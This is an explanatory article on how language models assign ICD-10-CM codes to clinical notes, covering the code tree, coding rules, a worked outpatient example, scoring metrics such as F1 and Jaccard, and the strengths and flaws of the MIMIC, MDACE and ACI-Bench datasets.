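# Automated ICD Coding of Clinical Notes by Language Models: Errors, Evaluation and Safe Use

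## How clinical notes become ICD codes

The International Classification of Diseases (ICD) is the World Health Organization's catalogue of diseases and other health problems, each with a short alphanumeric code. Clinical coding is the work of turning clinicians' notes about a patient into these codes. For diagnoses, the United States uses its own version of the tenth revision, ICD-10-CM, which has more than 70,000 codes. A separate American set, ICD-10-PCS, covers hospital inpatient procedures. Its current edition has 79,256 codes, according to *FY 2027 ICD-10-PCS code set and guidelines released*, a notice from ACDIS, an association of clinical documentation specialists. Researchers have mostly tested language models on the diagnosis codes.

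Health services need codes because free text is hard to count. NHS England's *National Clinical Coding Standards ICD-10 5th Edition for Morbidity Coding* (2024) lists the main uses: epidemiologists study how often diseases occur, managers plan staffing and clinics, and hospital auditors compare outcomes. Regional health boards in England also use the codes to reimburse hospitals, as UK LLC's *Coded variables in NHS England datasets* explains. American hospitals put them on their bills, and the federal health-data law HIPAA requires coders there to follow the *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting FY 2027* (2026) from two federal agencies: the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the public insurance programme Medicare, and the National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS).

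In English hospitals, specialist coders assign the codes after the patient's discharge, while in other settings clinicians enter the information themselves. *Code Like Humans* (Motzfeldt, Edin and colleagues, 2025) reports that training for a coding certificate takes several months. Under the American rules, the provider (the physician or other practitioner legally accountable for the diagnosis) decides whether the patient has a condition, and a coder may not infer one from a laboratory value. When the record is unclear or contradictory, the coder sends the provider a question, called a query.

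Language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots, can now also read a note and propose codes. Judging these codes requires some knowledge of how a trained person chooses a code.

### The code tree

Coders call the official tree of ICD-10-CM codes the tabular list. It divides into chapters, by body system or type of condition, and each chapter divides again. One branch runs like this:

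- Chapter 9, Diseases of the circulatory system (I00–I99)
  - Block I10–I1A, Hypertensive diseases
    - Category I12, Hypertensive chronic kidney disease
      - Code I12.9, the same disease at stages 1 to 4 or with no stage specified

A category has three characters, and up to four more can narrow its meaning. For example, S72.141D stands for a displaced intertrochanteric fracture of the right femur, at a follow-up encounter, with the bone healing routinely. Only codes at the end of a branch are billable, meaning that they can be used on a claim. HCC Buddy, a commercial lookup site, marks I12 as non-billable in the edition for fiscal year 2027, so a coder has to continue to I12.9 or to I12.0, which is for kidney disease at stage 5 or end stage. Yuan, Shing and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models*, count about 72,000 billable codes. They call codes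 that share a parent "siblings" and codes that share only a grandparent "cousins".

The distance between two codes in the ICD tree is an unreliable guide to their medical similarity. Motzfeldt and colleagues found that sepsis appears 39 times in the tree, across several chapters. For example, A22.7 is sepsis from anthrax and T81.44 is sepsis after a procedure. A coder who started at the top of the tree would have little reason to look in both places.

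### The index, the notes and the guidelines

The alphabetical index lists clinical terms with the codes they lead to. Under "sepsis", for example, it has subterms such as "anthrax" and "postprocedural", each with its own code. The code next to the main term is the default, used when the clinician gave no further detail. Codes in the index are often incomplete. A dash at the end of a code means that more characters follow, and the coder can choose them only in the tabular list. CMS and NCHS tell coders to start every search in the index and finish it in the tabular list, and warn that starting in the tabular list leads to errors.

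The tabular list also contains instructional notes that link codes to one another. Under the code for an underlying disease, "use additional code" means the coder should add a second code to complete the description, if the record contains the detail. The matching note, "code first", appears under the code for the consequence and means the underlying disease must be listed before it. For dementia in Parkinson's disease, the coder lists a code from category G20 for Parkinson's disease and then one from F02 for the dementia. A code from F02 may never come first. Both notes also occur outside such pairs, for example where an infection code needs a further code for the bacterium.

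An "excludes1" note lists codes that a coder may not report together with the code above it, because the two conditions cannot occur together. The standard example is the congenital and acquired forms of one disease. The coder may still report both codes if the conditions are clearly unrelated. For example, F45.8, a code for certain psychosomatic disorders, has an excludes1 note for G47.63, sleep-related teeth grinding, because F45.8 also covers teeth grinding. But F45.8 covers psychogenic menstrual pain too, so a patient with that and sleep-related grinding gets both codes. An "excludes2" note lists conditions that the patient may have at the same time, and the coder may report both.

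A note at a category applies to every code beneath it. Veroscribe, a commercial reference, lists no excludes1 note in its 2027 entry for I12.9, and there is none at that code itself. RapidClaims' *I12.9 Hypertensive chronic kidney disease with stage 1 through stage 4* reproduces the 2026 entry along with the notes from the category above, I12. An excludes1 note there rules out all of I15, secondary hypertension, and software that looks up only the final code will miss it.

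The third official resource is the coding guidelines, which CMS and NCHS reissue every year along with a revised code set. The edition in force since 1 October 2026 is 121 pages long and has four sections. The first contains the conventions, the general rules and the rules for individual chapters. The second and third apply to hospital stays, and cover choosing the principal diagnosis and the additional diagnoses respectively. The fourth covers outpatient visits. If a guideline conflicts with an instruction in the tabular list, the tabular list takes precedence.

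### How a coder works through a record

Motzfeldt and colleagues describe the routine of the British National Health Service as four steps: analyse, locate, assign, verify.

The coder first analyses the record of the encounter, which may include many documents from one hospital stay or visit, and picks out the conditions that may need a code. NHS England counts handwritten notes, letters between clinicians, nursing pathways, histology reports and test results among a coder's sources. The coder then locates each condition in the alphabetical index, under whatever term the index uses, to get candidate codes. To assign a code, the coder follows each candidate into the tabular list, down to the billable level that fits the documentation. Finally, the coder verifies the whole list by looking for codes that exclude each other, adding companion codes where an instructional note requires them, and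 putting everything in the right order.

A professional coder takes about 30 minutes on average to code an inpatient case, according to earlier work cited by Motzfeldt and colleagues. Gan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report in *Enhancing LLM Medical Coding with Structured External Knowledge* that some hospitals have had coding backlogs of more than a year.

### Why the task is hard

The size of the code set is the obvious obstacle to accurate coding. For one outpatient note, a coder picks up to 12 codes from a set of 72,000. Many of the wrong codes differ from the right one by a single character, which indicates the stage of a disease or the side of the body.

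Clinicians also write "HTN" and "T2DM" instead of code titles, or describe chronic kidney disease as severe without giving its stage. CMS and NCHS equate severe chronic kidney disease with stage 4, so the coder can still assign a specific code, N18.4. Other everyday words have no such equivalent. For type 2 diabetes, "resolved" does not count as "in remission", so the coder has to query the provider.

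Conditions can also be hard to find in long notes. Notes in MIMIC, the hospital database that most research on automated coding uses, run up to 8,500 tokens (words or pieces of words), and a condition may be mentioned in only one line, which can be enough to require a code. The outpatient rules require a code for every documented condition that is present at the visit and needs or affects care, but exclude conditions that earlier treatment has cured. A breast cancer that a surgeon removed years ago, with no treatment since and no sign of disease, gets a personal-history code from category Z85 instead of an active-cancer code, even though the note may still use the word "cancer".

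Some rules depend on the rest of the code list. Gan and colleagues note that the guidelines forbid R03.0, the code for a raised blood pressure reading, once the provider has diagnosed hypertension. If a provider documents both abuse of and dependence on the same drug, the coder reports only the dependence. A system that checks each code against the note separately cannot catch violations of these rules, because the note supports each code on its own.

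Other rules depend on the care setting. If a hospital discharges an inpatient with "probable" pneumonia, the coder reports pneumonia as though the diagnosis were certain. In a clinic, the coder instead reports the symptoms or findings. Some diagnoses are exceptions to the inpatient rule, such as HIV, which coders report only when it is confirmed.

Trained coders disagree about which codes to assign. Gan and colleagues cite earlier studies in which two coders shared between 31% and 53% of all the codes either one assigned.

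### An outpatient note and its five codes

The following note is invented. It is short, but it contains most of the difficulties above.

> Follow-up for blood pressure and kidney function. Hypertension, stable. CKD stage 3b; repeat labs in three months. Type 2 diabetes, diet-controlled; keep to current diet. Left knee pain due to primary osteoarthritis of the left knee; refer to physical therapy. Possible gout, check uric acid. Allergic to penicillin.

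CKD stands for chronic kidney disease. The correct list has five codes, and each line of the note has at least one plausible wrong answer.

| In the note | Correct code | Title | Plausible wrong code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypertension | I12.9 | Hypertensive chronic kidney disease with stage 1 through stage 4 or unspecified chronic kidney disease | I10, essential hypertension |
| CKD stage 3b | N18.32 | Chronic kidney disease, stage 3b | N18.30, stage 3 unspecified |
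| Type 2 diabetes, diet-controlled | E11.22 | Type 2 diabetes mellitus with diabetic chronic kidney disease | E11.9, without complications |
| Left knee pain, primary osteoarthritis | M17.12 | Unilateral primary osteoarthritis, left knee | M25.562, pain in left knee |
| Possible gout | none | | M10.9, gout, unspecified |
| Penicillin allergy | Z88.0 | Allergy status to penicillin | T36.0X5A, adverse effect of penicillins |

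Hypertension by itself would be coded I10, but this patient also has chronic kidney disease, which the index lists under hypertension after the word "with". In ICD-10-CM, "with" means the coder must presume that one condition caused the other, even if the provider never linked them, unless the documentation clearly states that they are unrelated. The clinician here did not write that they are unrelated, so the coder uses category I12. Within that category, the coder chooses I12.9 over I12.0 because the kidney disease is stage 3b and I12.9 covers stages 1 through 4. The coder does not also report I10, because I12.9 is a combination code that already includes the hypertension.

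I12.9 does not record the stage of the patient's chronic kidney disease, so its "use additional code" note requires a code from N18.1–N18.4 or N18.9. CMS and NCHS list stage 3 under N18.30 to N18.32, and N18.32 is stage 3b. N18.3 is not billable because it is subdivided into these codes.

The index also links type 2 diabetes to chronic kidney disease through "with", so the coder presumes that the kidney disease is diabetic and assigns E11.22 instead of E11.9. The same kidney disease thus counts as a consequence of both hypertension and diabetes, and N18.32 gives its stage for both. "Diet-controlled" adds no code, but it means that the coder leaves out Z79.4 and Z79.84, the codes for long-term use of insulin and of oral diabetes drugs. It does not justify E11.A, type 2 diabetes in remission, which requires a provider to document the remission. The classification's codes for diet-controlled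 diabetes apply only to gestational diabetes.

If the provider had attributed the hypertension to the diabetes, that small change in wording would create a conflict at the first step. Hypertension secondary to another disease belongs in I15, but the presumption about kidney disease still leads to I12, and the excludes1 note at I12 forbids using the two together. *Chronic Kidney Disease in a Patient with Hypertension Associated with Diabetes* (2026), published in AHA Coding Clinic, the American Hospital Association's advice series for coders, presents a query about this conflict in a patient with stage 3b disease.

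The provider documented both knee pain and its cause, osteoarthritis. Coders do not report symptoms that routinely accompany a diagnosed disease, so they drop M25.562 (left knee pain) and code the osteoarthritis. The index lists primary osteoarthritis of the knee as M17.1-, where the dash marks a missing character. The tabular list supplies that character, which is 1 for the right knee and 2 for the left, so the code is M17.12. If the clinician had written only "left knee pain", M25.562 would have been correct.

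"Possible gout" gets no code because this is an outpatient visit. CMS and NCHS name "possible" in their list of uncertain terms for inpatients but not in the outpatient list, which includes "probable", "suspected" and "working diagnosis". But the outpatient list also covers "other similar terms indicating uncertainty", so the rule still applies. The osteoarthritis already explains the knee pain, so the pain gets no separate code. If "possible gout" appeared in the discharge summary of a hospital stay, the coder would report M10.9.

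The penicillin allergy is coded Z88.0. CMS and NCHS list category Z88 among their status codes, which record lasting facts about a patient that may affect treatment. T36.0X5A would mean that the patient was having a reaction to penicillin now.

The order of the five codes also follows from the notes. An outpatient claim starts with the condition chiefly responsible for the visit, here I12.9. N18.32 has to come after both I12.9 and E11.22 because each requires it as an additional code. The claim therefore lists the codes in the order I12.9, E11.22, N18.32, M17.12, Z88.0. Precision and recall, the usual scores for automated coding, do not measure whether the order is correct.

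## Scoring a set of predicted codes

To score a coding system, an evaluator compares the codes it returned for an encounter with the reference codes, which human coders assigned. The standard scores treat both lists as sets, and each code counts as one of three things:

- A true positive (TP) is a code in both sets.
- A false positive (FP) is a code that the system returned but the human coders did not assign.
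- A false negative (FN) is a missed code: the human coders assigned it and the system did not return it.

Three scores follow from these counts:

- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of the system's codes that are right.
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of the reference codes that the system found.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is the same as 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

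F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and it stays close to the lower of the two. A system that returned every billable code for every note would have perfect recall and almost no precision. The ordinary average of the two would be about 0.5, but F1 would be close to zero.

### One note, several scores

Suppose a system reads the follow-up note from the previous section, whose reference codes are I12.9, N18.32, E11.22, M17.12 and Z88.0. It returns I10, N18.32, E11.22, M17.11, M25.562 and M10.9. N18.32 and E11.22 are right, and the other four are wrong. The system misses I12.9, M17.12 and Z88.0. Precision is 2/6 = 0.33, recall is 2/5 = 0.40 and F1 is 4/11 = 0.36.

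With exact matching, a nearly correct code lowers F1 more than omitting the code. The system predicted M17.11 (osteoarthritis of the right knee) instead of M17.12 (left knee), so M17.11 is a false positive and M17.12 is a false negative. If the system had left out M17.11 and changed nothing else, F1 would have risen to 0.40.

Yuan and colleagues therefore also report prefix matches. Under prefix-1 matching, a predicted code counts as right if it agrees with a reference code at every level except the last, and prefix-2 matching ignores the last two levels. M17.11 and M17.12 both sit under M17.1, so M17.11 now counts as right. That makes three right, three wrong and two missed, and F1 rises to 6/11 = 0.55. The other errors remain because the codes are not close enough in the hierarchy. For example, I10 is not under I12.

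The same paper's prefix overlap ratio gives partial credit based on how much of their ancestry the predicted and reference codes share. M17.11 and M17.12 share four of their five levels: the chapter, the osteoarthritis block, M17 and M17.1. I10 and I12.9 would earn less because they share only the chapter and the block for hypertensive diseases.

The choice of score can change which system looks better. When Yuan and colleagues tested models on outpatient notes with a simple prompt, Claude Sonnet 3.5 v2 had the best exact F1, 0.43 against 0.42 for the smaller Claude Haiku 3. Haiku led on prefix-1 matches, 0.51 to 0.50, and Sonnet led on the overlap ratio, 0.64 to 0.62. Gaps this small mean little on a test set of 120 notes.

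Prefix matching has an older relative. Falis, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *CoPHE*, worked with ICD-9, the previous revision, and added the ancestors of every code to both sets before comparing them. Simply adding them loses information. If a system returns both N18.31 and N18.32, kidney disease at stages 3a and 3b, the parent N18.3 is in both sets and counts as one match, although a patient can have only one stage. So they counted the codes beneath each ancestor. With x predicted codes and y reference codes under it:

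- TP = min(x, y)
- FP = max(x − y, 0)
- FN = max(y − x, 0)

For N18.3, x is 2 and y is 1, which gives one true positive and one false positive. On the best of three older neural models, F1 was 0.642 with exact matching, 0.685 with plain ancestor sets and 0.665 with counts. Falis and colleagues recommend reporting such scores alongside exact ones. This is sensible because payers and researchers receive the exact code, so a prediction of M17.11 still gives them the wrong knee.

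The strictest measure is the exact match ratio, the share of encounters for which the predicted set equals the reference set. The example note scores 0. Motzfeldt and colleagues report a ratio of 0.01 or 0.02 for every system they tested on MDACE, a set of MIMIC hospital records that professional coders coded again. Human coders do much better. *Aligning AI Research with the Needs of Clinical Coding Workflows* (Gan, Rybinski and colleagues, 2025) cites British studies in which coders got 54% and 67.5% of cases entirely right, though the comparison is rough because those studies used different records and reviewers. The ratio still matters for staffing, because a person has to go back through the record to find even one wrong code.

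The same paper recommends the Jaccard score, TP / (TP + FP + FN), because audits of human coders often use it. In the example, it is 2/9 = 0.22. On a single encounter, Jaccard and F1 always rank systems in the same order, but Jaccard is lower except when both are 0 or both are 1, so a Jaccard score is not directly comparable with an F1.

### Averaging over many encounters

A test set has hundreds of encounters, and there are three common ways to combine their results. The example's second encounter is a patient with only hypertension. The system returns the one reference code, I10.

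| | TP | FP | FN | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First encounter | 2 | 4 | 3 | 0.36 |
| Second encounter | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Mean of the two F1 scores (per-encounter) | | | | 0.68 |
| F1 from the summed counts (micro) | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0.46 |

The per-encounter mean gives an easy encounter with one code as much weight as an encounter with five. Micro-averaging adds up the counts across encounters before computing the score, so encounters with many codes weigh more, and so do common codes.

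Per-encounter averages can also be inflated when many notes have no codes to find. In *Extracting Cardiorespiratory Symptoms From Clinical Notes Using Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Bai, Cui and Finkelstein (2026) used a test set where many notes had no reference code in the range they studied. They at first counted an empty prediction for such a note as a perfect match, then added micro scores because the first method could inflate the result. Adding eight notes with no reference codes and empty predictions to the two encounters above would raise the per-encounter mean from 0.68 to 0.94, while the micro F1 would stay at 0.46.

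Macro-averaging computes F1 for each code across all encounters and then takes the unweighted mean. In the example, N18.32 and E11.22 score 1, I10 scores 0.67 because it was right once and wrong once, and every other code scores 0. The mean is 0.44 over the six codes in the reference lists, 0.30 if the three codes that only the system used are included, and nearly zero over all of ICD-10-CM. The score therefore depends on which codes are averaged. A replication study, *Automated Medical Coding on MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV* (2023), found that earlier work had calculated macro F1 poorly and that the correction doubled it.

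Macro scores mostly reflect rare codes, because they weight every code equally and most codes in use are rare. Motzfeldt and colleagues cite evidence that supervised classifiers, which are trained on coded notes to score each code in a fixed list, achieve a higher F1 on a code as its number of training examples rises to about 100, after which F1 levels off. A system with a low macro F1 and a decent micro F1 usually handles common diagnoses and fails on rare ones. Macro F1 is also noisy, since one lucky guess can move a rare code's F1 from 0 to 1.

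Scoring groups of codes separately is more informative than either average. In *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding*, Yock, Cao and colleagues (2026) grouped codes by how often they occur in the training data and computed a micro F1 for each group. They found that PLM-ICD, the usual example of a supervised classifier, scored 0.23 on rare codes and 0.66 on common ones. They also used a separate set of notes to score systems on injury codes and the codes for an injury's cause and place. The system of Motzfeldt and colleagues, running on Claude Opus 4.6, had the best result of all on rare codes in general, 0.56, but scored no more than 0.03 in any group on the injury set. A single overall F1 would not show this weakness, which would matter to a buyer who runs an emergency department.

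### Choices that move the score

**Notes or encounters.** Systems often read the notes from a hospital stay one at a time. In their 2026 paper, Gan and colleagues merge the codes before scoring, taking the union of the predicted sets for all notes in an encounter and doing the same for the reference sets. Suppose a stay has two notes. The discharge summary has the reference codes J18.9 (pneumonia) and I10 (hypertension), and the system finds both. The radiology report has only J18.9, but the system returns R91.8 (an abnormal lung finding) instead. Scored note by note with summed counts, the system has two codes right, one wrong and one missed, for an F1 of 0.67. After merging, F1 rises to 0.80 because the system found J18.9 in the discharge summary, so it no longer counts as missed. R91.8 still counts as an error because a union keeps every predicted code. Merging matches how coders work,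 since they assign codes to the whole stay.

**Number of characters compared.** Bai and colleagues compared only the first three characters of each code, which suited their aim of finding symptoms but would be a poor test for billing. If the system in the running example had returned N18.30 and E11.9 instead of N18.32 and E11.22, it would have no exact matches and an F1 of 0, but it would score 0.55 at three characters. The effect is smaller in real systems. Gan and colleagues (2025) report that PLM-ICD's Jaccard score on MIMIC-IV is 0.42 on full codes, 0.45 on four characters and 0.51 on three. The paper compares this performance with a median accuracy of 83% for human coders in 32 British studies. The full-code score is the wrong one to use in that comparison, because most of those studies judged codes at four characters and some at three.

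**Which codes are scored.** Many papers report results on only the 50 most common codes in MIMIC-III. The 2025 paper found that these account for 34% of all code occurrences there, and that no hospital stay has all its codes among them. Even the 800 most common codes include every code for only about 20% of stays. Scoring only the top 50 can also reverse the ranking of models. A plain convolutional network beat a more elaborate model called CAML on the 50 codes but lost to it on the full set.

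The opposite setting is the full code space, in which the system may return any ICD-10-CM code. Motzfeldt and colleagues tested one version of their system both ways on MDACE. It had a micro F1 of 0.38 and a macro F1 of 0.24 when choosing from the roughly 1,000 codes that occur in the dataset, but only 0.32 and 0.14 when choosing from all 70,000 codes. The lower figures are the relevant ones for a hospital, which doesn't know in advance which codes its notes will need.

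A supervised classifier gives each code a score, and the evaluator sets the threshold above which a code counts as predicted. A lower threshold favours recall over precision. Many studies used 0.5 without giving a reason, according to the 2025 paper, while the replication study chose the value with the best micro F1 on separate validation notes. Some papers avoid thresholds by reporting AUC-ROC, which measures how reliably a right code scores above a wrong one. A high AUC-ROC is easy to achieve because almost every code is wrong for any given note. PLM-ICD has a macro AUC-ROC above 95% on three versions of MIMIC, but its mean average precision, which summarises precision across thresholds, is below 70% on all of them. A language model that only returns a list of codes has no threshold to vary, so it can be evaluated only with the scores for sets.

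### Errors that count the same

Deleting any one of the five codes from the correct list for the example note gives a precision of 1, a recall of 0.8 and an F1 of 0.89, but the consequences differ. Without Z88.0, the coded record no longer shows the penicillin allergy. Without I12.9, it lacks the main reason for the visit. Without N18.32, the list breaks the "use additional code" notes at both I12.9 and E11.22. F1 is also unaffected by order, so listing all five codes in reverse, with the allergy first, still gives an F1 of 1.

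Some researchers also score the order of the codes. *LTR-ICD* (2025) uses F1@K, which scores only the first K codes, and two ranking measures that are higher when the right codes are near the top. Order matters most for inpatients, since the first diagnosis usually has the most influence on the payment group.

F1 also weighs a wrong code and a missed code equally. *Deep Label-Wise Attentive Temporal Convolutional Networks Improve Medical Coding* (2026) argues that recall deserves more weight, because searching a whole record for a missing code takes longer than deleting a wrong one. Yuan and colleagues make the same point about human reviewers. This argument depends on having a reviewer, so it does not apply to autonomous coding, where wrong codes go to billing unchecked.

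Broken coding rules also have little effect on micro F1. *KREL* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives a language model the links between codes from the official notes, such as "code first" and "use additional code". Removing the links lowered micro F1 on MDACE only from 0.51 to 0.49, because just 30 of the 541 reference codes in the test depended on such a rule. The full system found 20 of those 30, the system of Motzfeldt and colleagues found 3, and a model that voted over several of its own answers found 6. Measuring that difference requires scoring the rule-dependent codes separately. Even then, recall on those codes does not penalize a list that contains every required code plus one that the guidelines forbid.

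## Choosing test notes and reference codes

A system can lose points because it misread the note, because the evidence for a code is in a document it never received, or because the human coder had different coding habits. F1 counts all three as system errors. The share of each varies by dataset, and most published results come from these six sets of reference codes.

| Dataset | Notes | Who assigned the codes | Code set and rules |
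|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | Critical care stays at one Boston hospital | The hospital, for billing | ICD-9 |
| MIMIC-IV | Discharge summaries from the same hospital | The hospital, for billing | ICD-9 or ICD-10, by date of stay |
| MDACE | 302 stays from MIMIC-III | Professional coders hired for the study | ICD-10, 2021 rules |
| MDACE-2025 | The 61 stays in MDACE's test portion | One certified coder | ICD-10, April 2025 rules |
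| ACI-Bench, Yuan codes | 207 staged outpatient visits | Two expert annotators, with arbitration | ICD-10-CM |
| ACI-Bench, MedCodER codes | Visits from the same collection | One coder | ICD-10-CM |

### MIMIC: codes from the whole hospital record

MIMIC-III contains the records of critical care patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center and the hospital's ICD-9 billing codes. American hospitals stopped using ICD-9 in 2015. MIMIC-IV has both ICD-9 and ICD-10 codes, and *From Documents to Spans* (2026) calls it the largest public dataset with ICD-10 codes. Only MIMIC-III lacks them, although Yuan and colleagues write that both datasets use ICD-9 instead of ICD-10.

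The hospital's coders worked from the record of the whole stay, while researchers usually give a system only the discharge summary. Neither dataset records which note supports which code. *From Documents to Spans* points out that some MIMIC-IV codes are based on notes missing from the dataset. If a system reads the summary correctly and omits such a code, the test still counts the code as missed. Training on the same data is worse because it rewards a model for guessing codes that its input note does not support.

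In *MDACE*, Cheng, Jafari and colleagues (2023) measured how far the MIMIC-III codes differ from what a coder would assign today. Professional coders reviewed 302 stays, confirmed 2,370 of the hospital's 5,250 codes (45%), and added 1,044 that the hospital had not assigned. Scored against the new list, the hospital's codes have a precision of 0.45, a recall of 0.69 and an F1 of 0.55.

The gap is partly due to missing documents. More than 37% of the stays had no operative note, so the new coders could not assign codes for the operations. These codes made up a third of the unconfirmed codes. Cheng and colleagues suspect that changes in coding standards explain much of the rest, but they could not check this because nobody has documented how the hospital coded its records. They also cite an earlier study that recoded 508 discharge summaries and found similarly low agreement with the MIMIC codes.

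MIMIC is still useful for training supervised classifiers, which need tens of thousands of coded notes, and for comparing classifiers trained on the same split, but it is unreliable for judging whether a particular code is right.

### MDACE: codes linked to evidence

Cheng and colleagues built MDACE to add the missing links between codes and the text of the notes. They drew hospital stays at random from the test portion of a standard MIMIC-III split and gave their coders every note that coding rules allow as a source. The coders highlighted the words that justified each code. A tester can therefore check both the code and the passage that a system quotes for it.

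MDACE contains 302 inpatient charts. A second team coded 52 of them again under the rules for billing a clinician's own work, which differ from the rules for billing the hospital stay. Later papers describe the dataset's size in ways that are easy to misread. Motzfeldt and colleagues, for example, list 302 inpatient charts and 52 professional-fee charts, which looks like a total of 354.

The two teams also had different instructions about evidence. Inpatient coders marked only enough text to justify each code, as they would at work, and produced 3,934 highlighted passages. Professional-fee coders tried to mark every supporting passage and produced 5,563 from far fewer stays. In the inpatient part, a system can therefore lose points for its evidence when it quotes a different but equally good sentence. Cheng and colleagues reduce this problem with a second score that accepts the same words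 anywhere in the record, but a synonym would still be marked wrong.

The discharge summary contains 87% of the evidence for inpatient coding, and physician notes contain most of the rest. For professional-fee coding, the summary contains only 28% of the evidence, less than the physician notes, and radiology reports contain 23%. A test that supplies only the discharge summary is therefore nearly fair for inpatient coding but not for professional-fee coding.

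#### What the agreement figures measure

MDACE has a reputation for very high agreement between coders, based on a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.97. Alpha compares the disagreement that researchers observe with the disagreement they would expect from chance:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Cheng and colleagues had the two coders on each team independently code the same three charts. Alpha was 0.53 for inpatient coding and 0.24 for professional fees. The coders then reviewed each other's work and discussed their differences, and a supervisor settled any that remained. After this review, alpha was 0.97 for inpatient coding and 0.96 for professional fees, and the coders started on the main batches.

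The higher figures therefore describe three charts on which the coders had already resolved their differences, so the figures had to be close to 1. Cheng and colleagues report no agreement figure for the other 299 charts. Gan and colleagues (2026) cite the 0.97 as agreement "across 384 inpatient encounters", but 384 is the number of inpatient annotations on the three charts, and MDACE has fewer encounters than that.

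The lower figures, by contrast, understate how often the coders chose the same code, because an annotation counted as a match only if both coders had marked the same place. In one case, both assigned I46.9, cardiac arrest of unspecified cause, but this counted as a disagreement because one had marked "asystole" in the discharge summary and the other "cardiac arrest" in a consultation note. Other disagreements were real. Some coders reported symptoms and the external causes of injuries while others left them out, since these codes are not essential for billing. In the professional-fee team, a less experienced coder assigned H49.20, an eye-muscle palsy, where the right code was S04.40XA, an injury to the nerve that controls the muscle. The initial alpha of 0.53 or 0.24 thus reflects the strict matching rule, differences in coding habits and mistakes.

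#### Cautions for testers

The MDACE coders could see the hospital's original codes and were instructed to look for evidence for each one, so their code lists are not fully independent of MIMIC. Because Cheng and colleagues also kept the unconfirmed hospital codes in the final lists, a tester should score only against the codes that have evidence. Some of the highlighted passages are incomplete, such as "effusions" where the note has "bilateral pleural effusions". A tester therefore cannot rely on these passages to check whether a system quotes the side of the body.

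MDACE is useful for testing whether a system can find supported codes in long records, as its records average more than 19,000 tokens per inpatient stay. But all the patients were in intensive care at one hospital, and the usual test set has only 61 of them. Motzfeldt and colleagues note that PLM-ICD has an advantage on MDACE because it was trained on data from the same intensive care units.

MDACE's files contain only codes and text positions, which a researcher must merge with the MIMIC notes under a credentialed-access licence. The licence also legally restricts where the notes can be processed. A hospital cannot paste them into a public chatbot, so Gan and colleagues ran their models locally or in a private cloud service.

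### MDACE-2025: one coder, newer rules

Gan and colleagues had one coder with two professional certifications recode MDACE's 61 test encounters under the April 2025 rules. The coder read all 116 notes, put each encounter's codes in order and explained difficult decisions in 7 encounters. MDACE's original codes are unordered, so tests of whether a system picks the right principal diagnosis should use the new version.

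The new codes average 14.8 per encounter, up from 11.1 for the old codes. They include 451 different diagnosis codes, up from 320, and 16 different procedure codes, down from 43. Alpha between the old and new codes was 0.67 for diagnoses and 0.41 for procedures. Systems tend to have higher precision and lower recall when scored against the longer lists.

Gan and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to updated guidelines, extra codes for history and allergies, and stricter limits on procedure codes. Their study design cannot separate the effects of rule changes from those of one person's judgement, and two details suggest that judgement played a part.

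The first concerns procedures. Gan and colleagues write that the 2025 guidelines require an operative note for a procedure code, and they give this as the main reason for the drop. But Cheng and colleagues had already written that only a procedure or operative note is acceptable for coding procedures, so the new coder may have applied an old rule more strictly.

The other concerns symptoms. The paper's count of codes beginning with R, which are mostly symptoms and abnormal findings, rose from 14 to 43. The original MDACE instructions told coders to leave out symptom codes whenever there was a definitive diagnosis. The official guidelines exclude only symptoms that routinely accompany the diagnosis. A coder who followed the guidelines instead of the MDACE instructions would add R codes even if no rule had changed.

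A second coder working under the 2025 rules would have shown how much the codes depend on who assigns them. Having the same coder also code the encounters under the 2021 rules would have isolated the effect of the new edition. Without either check, a system's lower score on MDACE-2025 is weak evidence that its knowledge is outdated.

### ACI-Bench: staged visits with codes added later

MIMIC and MDACE cover only hospital stays. For outpatient visits, most researchers use ACI-Bench, which Yim, Fu and colleagues created to test software that writes a visit note from a conversation (*ACI-BENCH*, 2023). It has 207 visits, none from MIMIC or real patients. For 112 visits, a doctor and a volunteer acted out a consultation from a list of symptoms. Medical experts wrote the other 95 conversations. A program drafted the notes, and scribes or physicians checked and rewrote them. The material was originally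 made for marketing demonstrations.

The dataset came without ICD codes, and Yim and colleagues list diagnosis codes among the features of real records that they did not model. Some later papers describe the dataset inaccurately. *MedDCR* (2025) describes the original as notes paired with ICD-10 codes, and Chen and colleagues say it links sentences to codes.

Two other teams supplied the codes. Baksi, Soba and colleagues (2025) published one set in *MedCodER*. For the other, Yuan and colleagues had two experts code each of the 207 notes and resolved disagreements by arbitration. Yuan's team calls the MedCodER codes less consistent and reports that outside clinical experts rated the Yuan set higher in quality. A later audit found a small difference between the two sets, which could be due to chance.

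In ACI-Bench, the coders and the system read the same note, which avoids the main problem with MIMIC. But its notes are easier to code than real ones. Yim and colleagues compared 20 of them with notes from 163 real family medicine visits. The real notes averaged 683 tokens and the ACI-Bench notes 492. The difference was largest in the patient's history, where old and resolved conditions tend to appear, though the section with the doctor's diagnosis and plan was longer in ACI-Bench.

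Yim and colleagues also deleted text that had no basis in the conversation. In one of their examples, the doctor ordered an MRI scan of the shoulder "to evaluate for a possible rotator cuff tear", and they deleted the quoted words. Outpatient coders must not code uncertain diagnoses like this one. A good score on ACI-Bench may therefore overstate how well a system avoids coding them.

The codes and notes are also free to download, so a recent model may have seen them in training. Each set's codes depend on the ICD edition its team used. One of the two sets includes Z28.310, for a patient unvaccinated against COVID-19, which took effect in April 2022, so that team used an edition from then or later. Before using either set, a tester should check that every reference code is still billable.

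### When two teams code the same notes

Two teams coded the same ACI-Bench notes, so researchers can measure how much human coders differ on the same note. *Decomposing Error and Style in Automated Clinical Coding* (Shing, Moriarty and colleagues, 2026) did this for 110 notes. Shing also co-wrote the paper that produced the Yuan codes.

The two sets contain 225 and 228 codes, or about two per note. Their average overlap per note, measured by the Jaccard score (J), is 73%. For a single note, F1 equals 2J / (1 + J), so the average F1 is between 0.73 and 0.84. One human team would score roughly this if the other team's codes were the reference. A system that scored 0.90 against one set would agree with that team more than the other human team does, perhaps because it had learned the team's habits.

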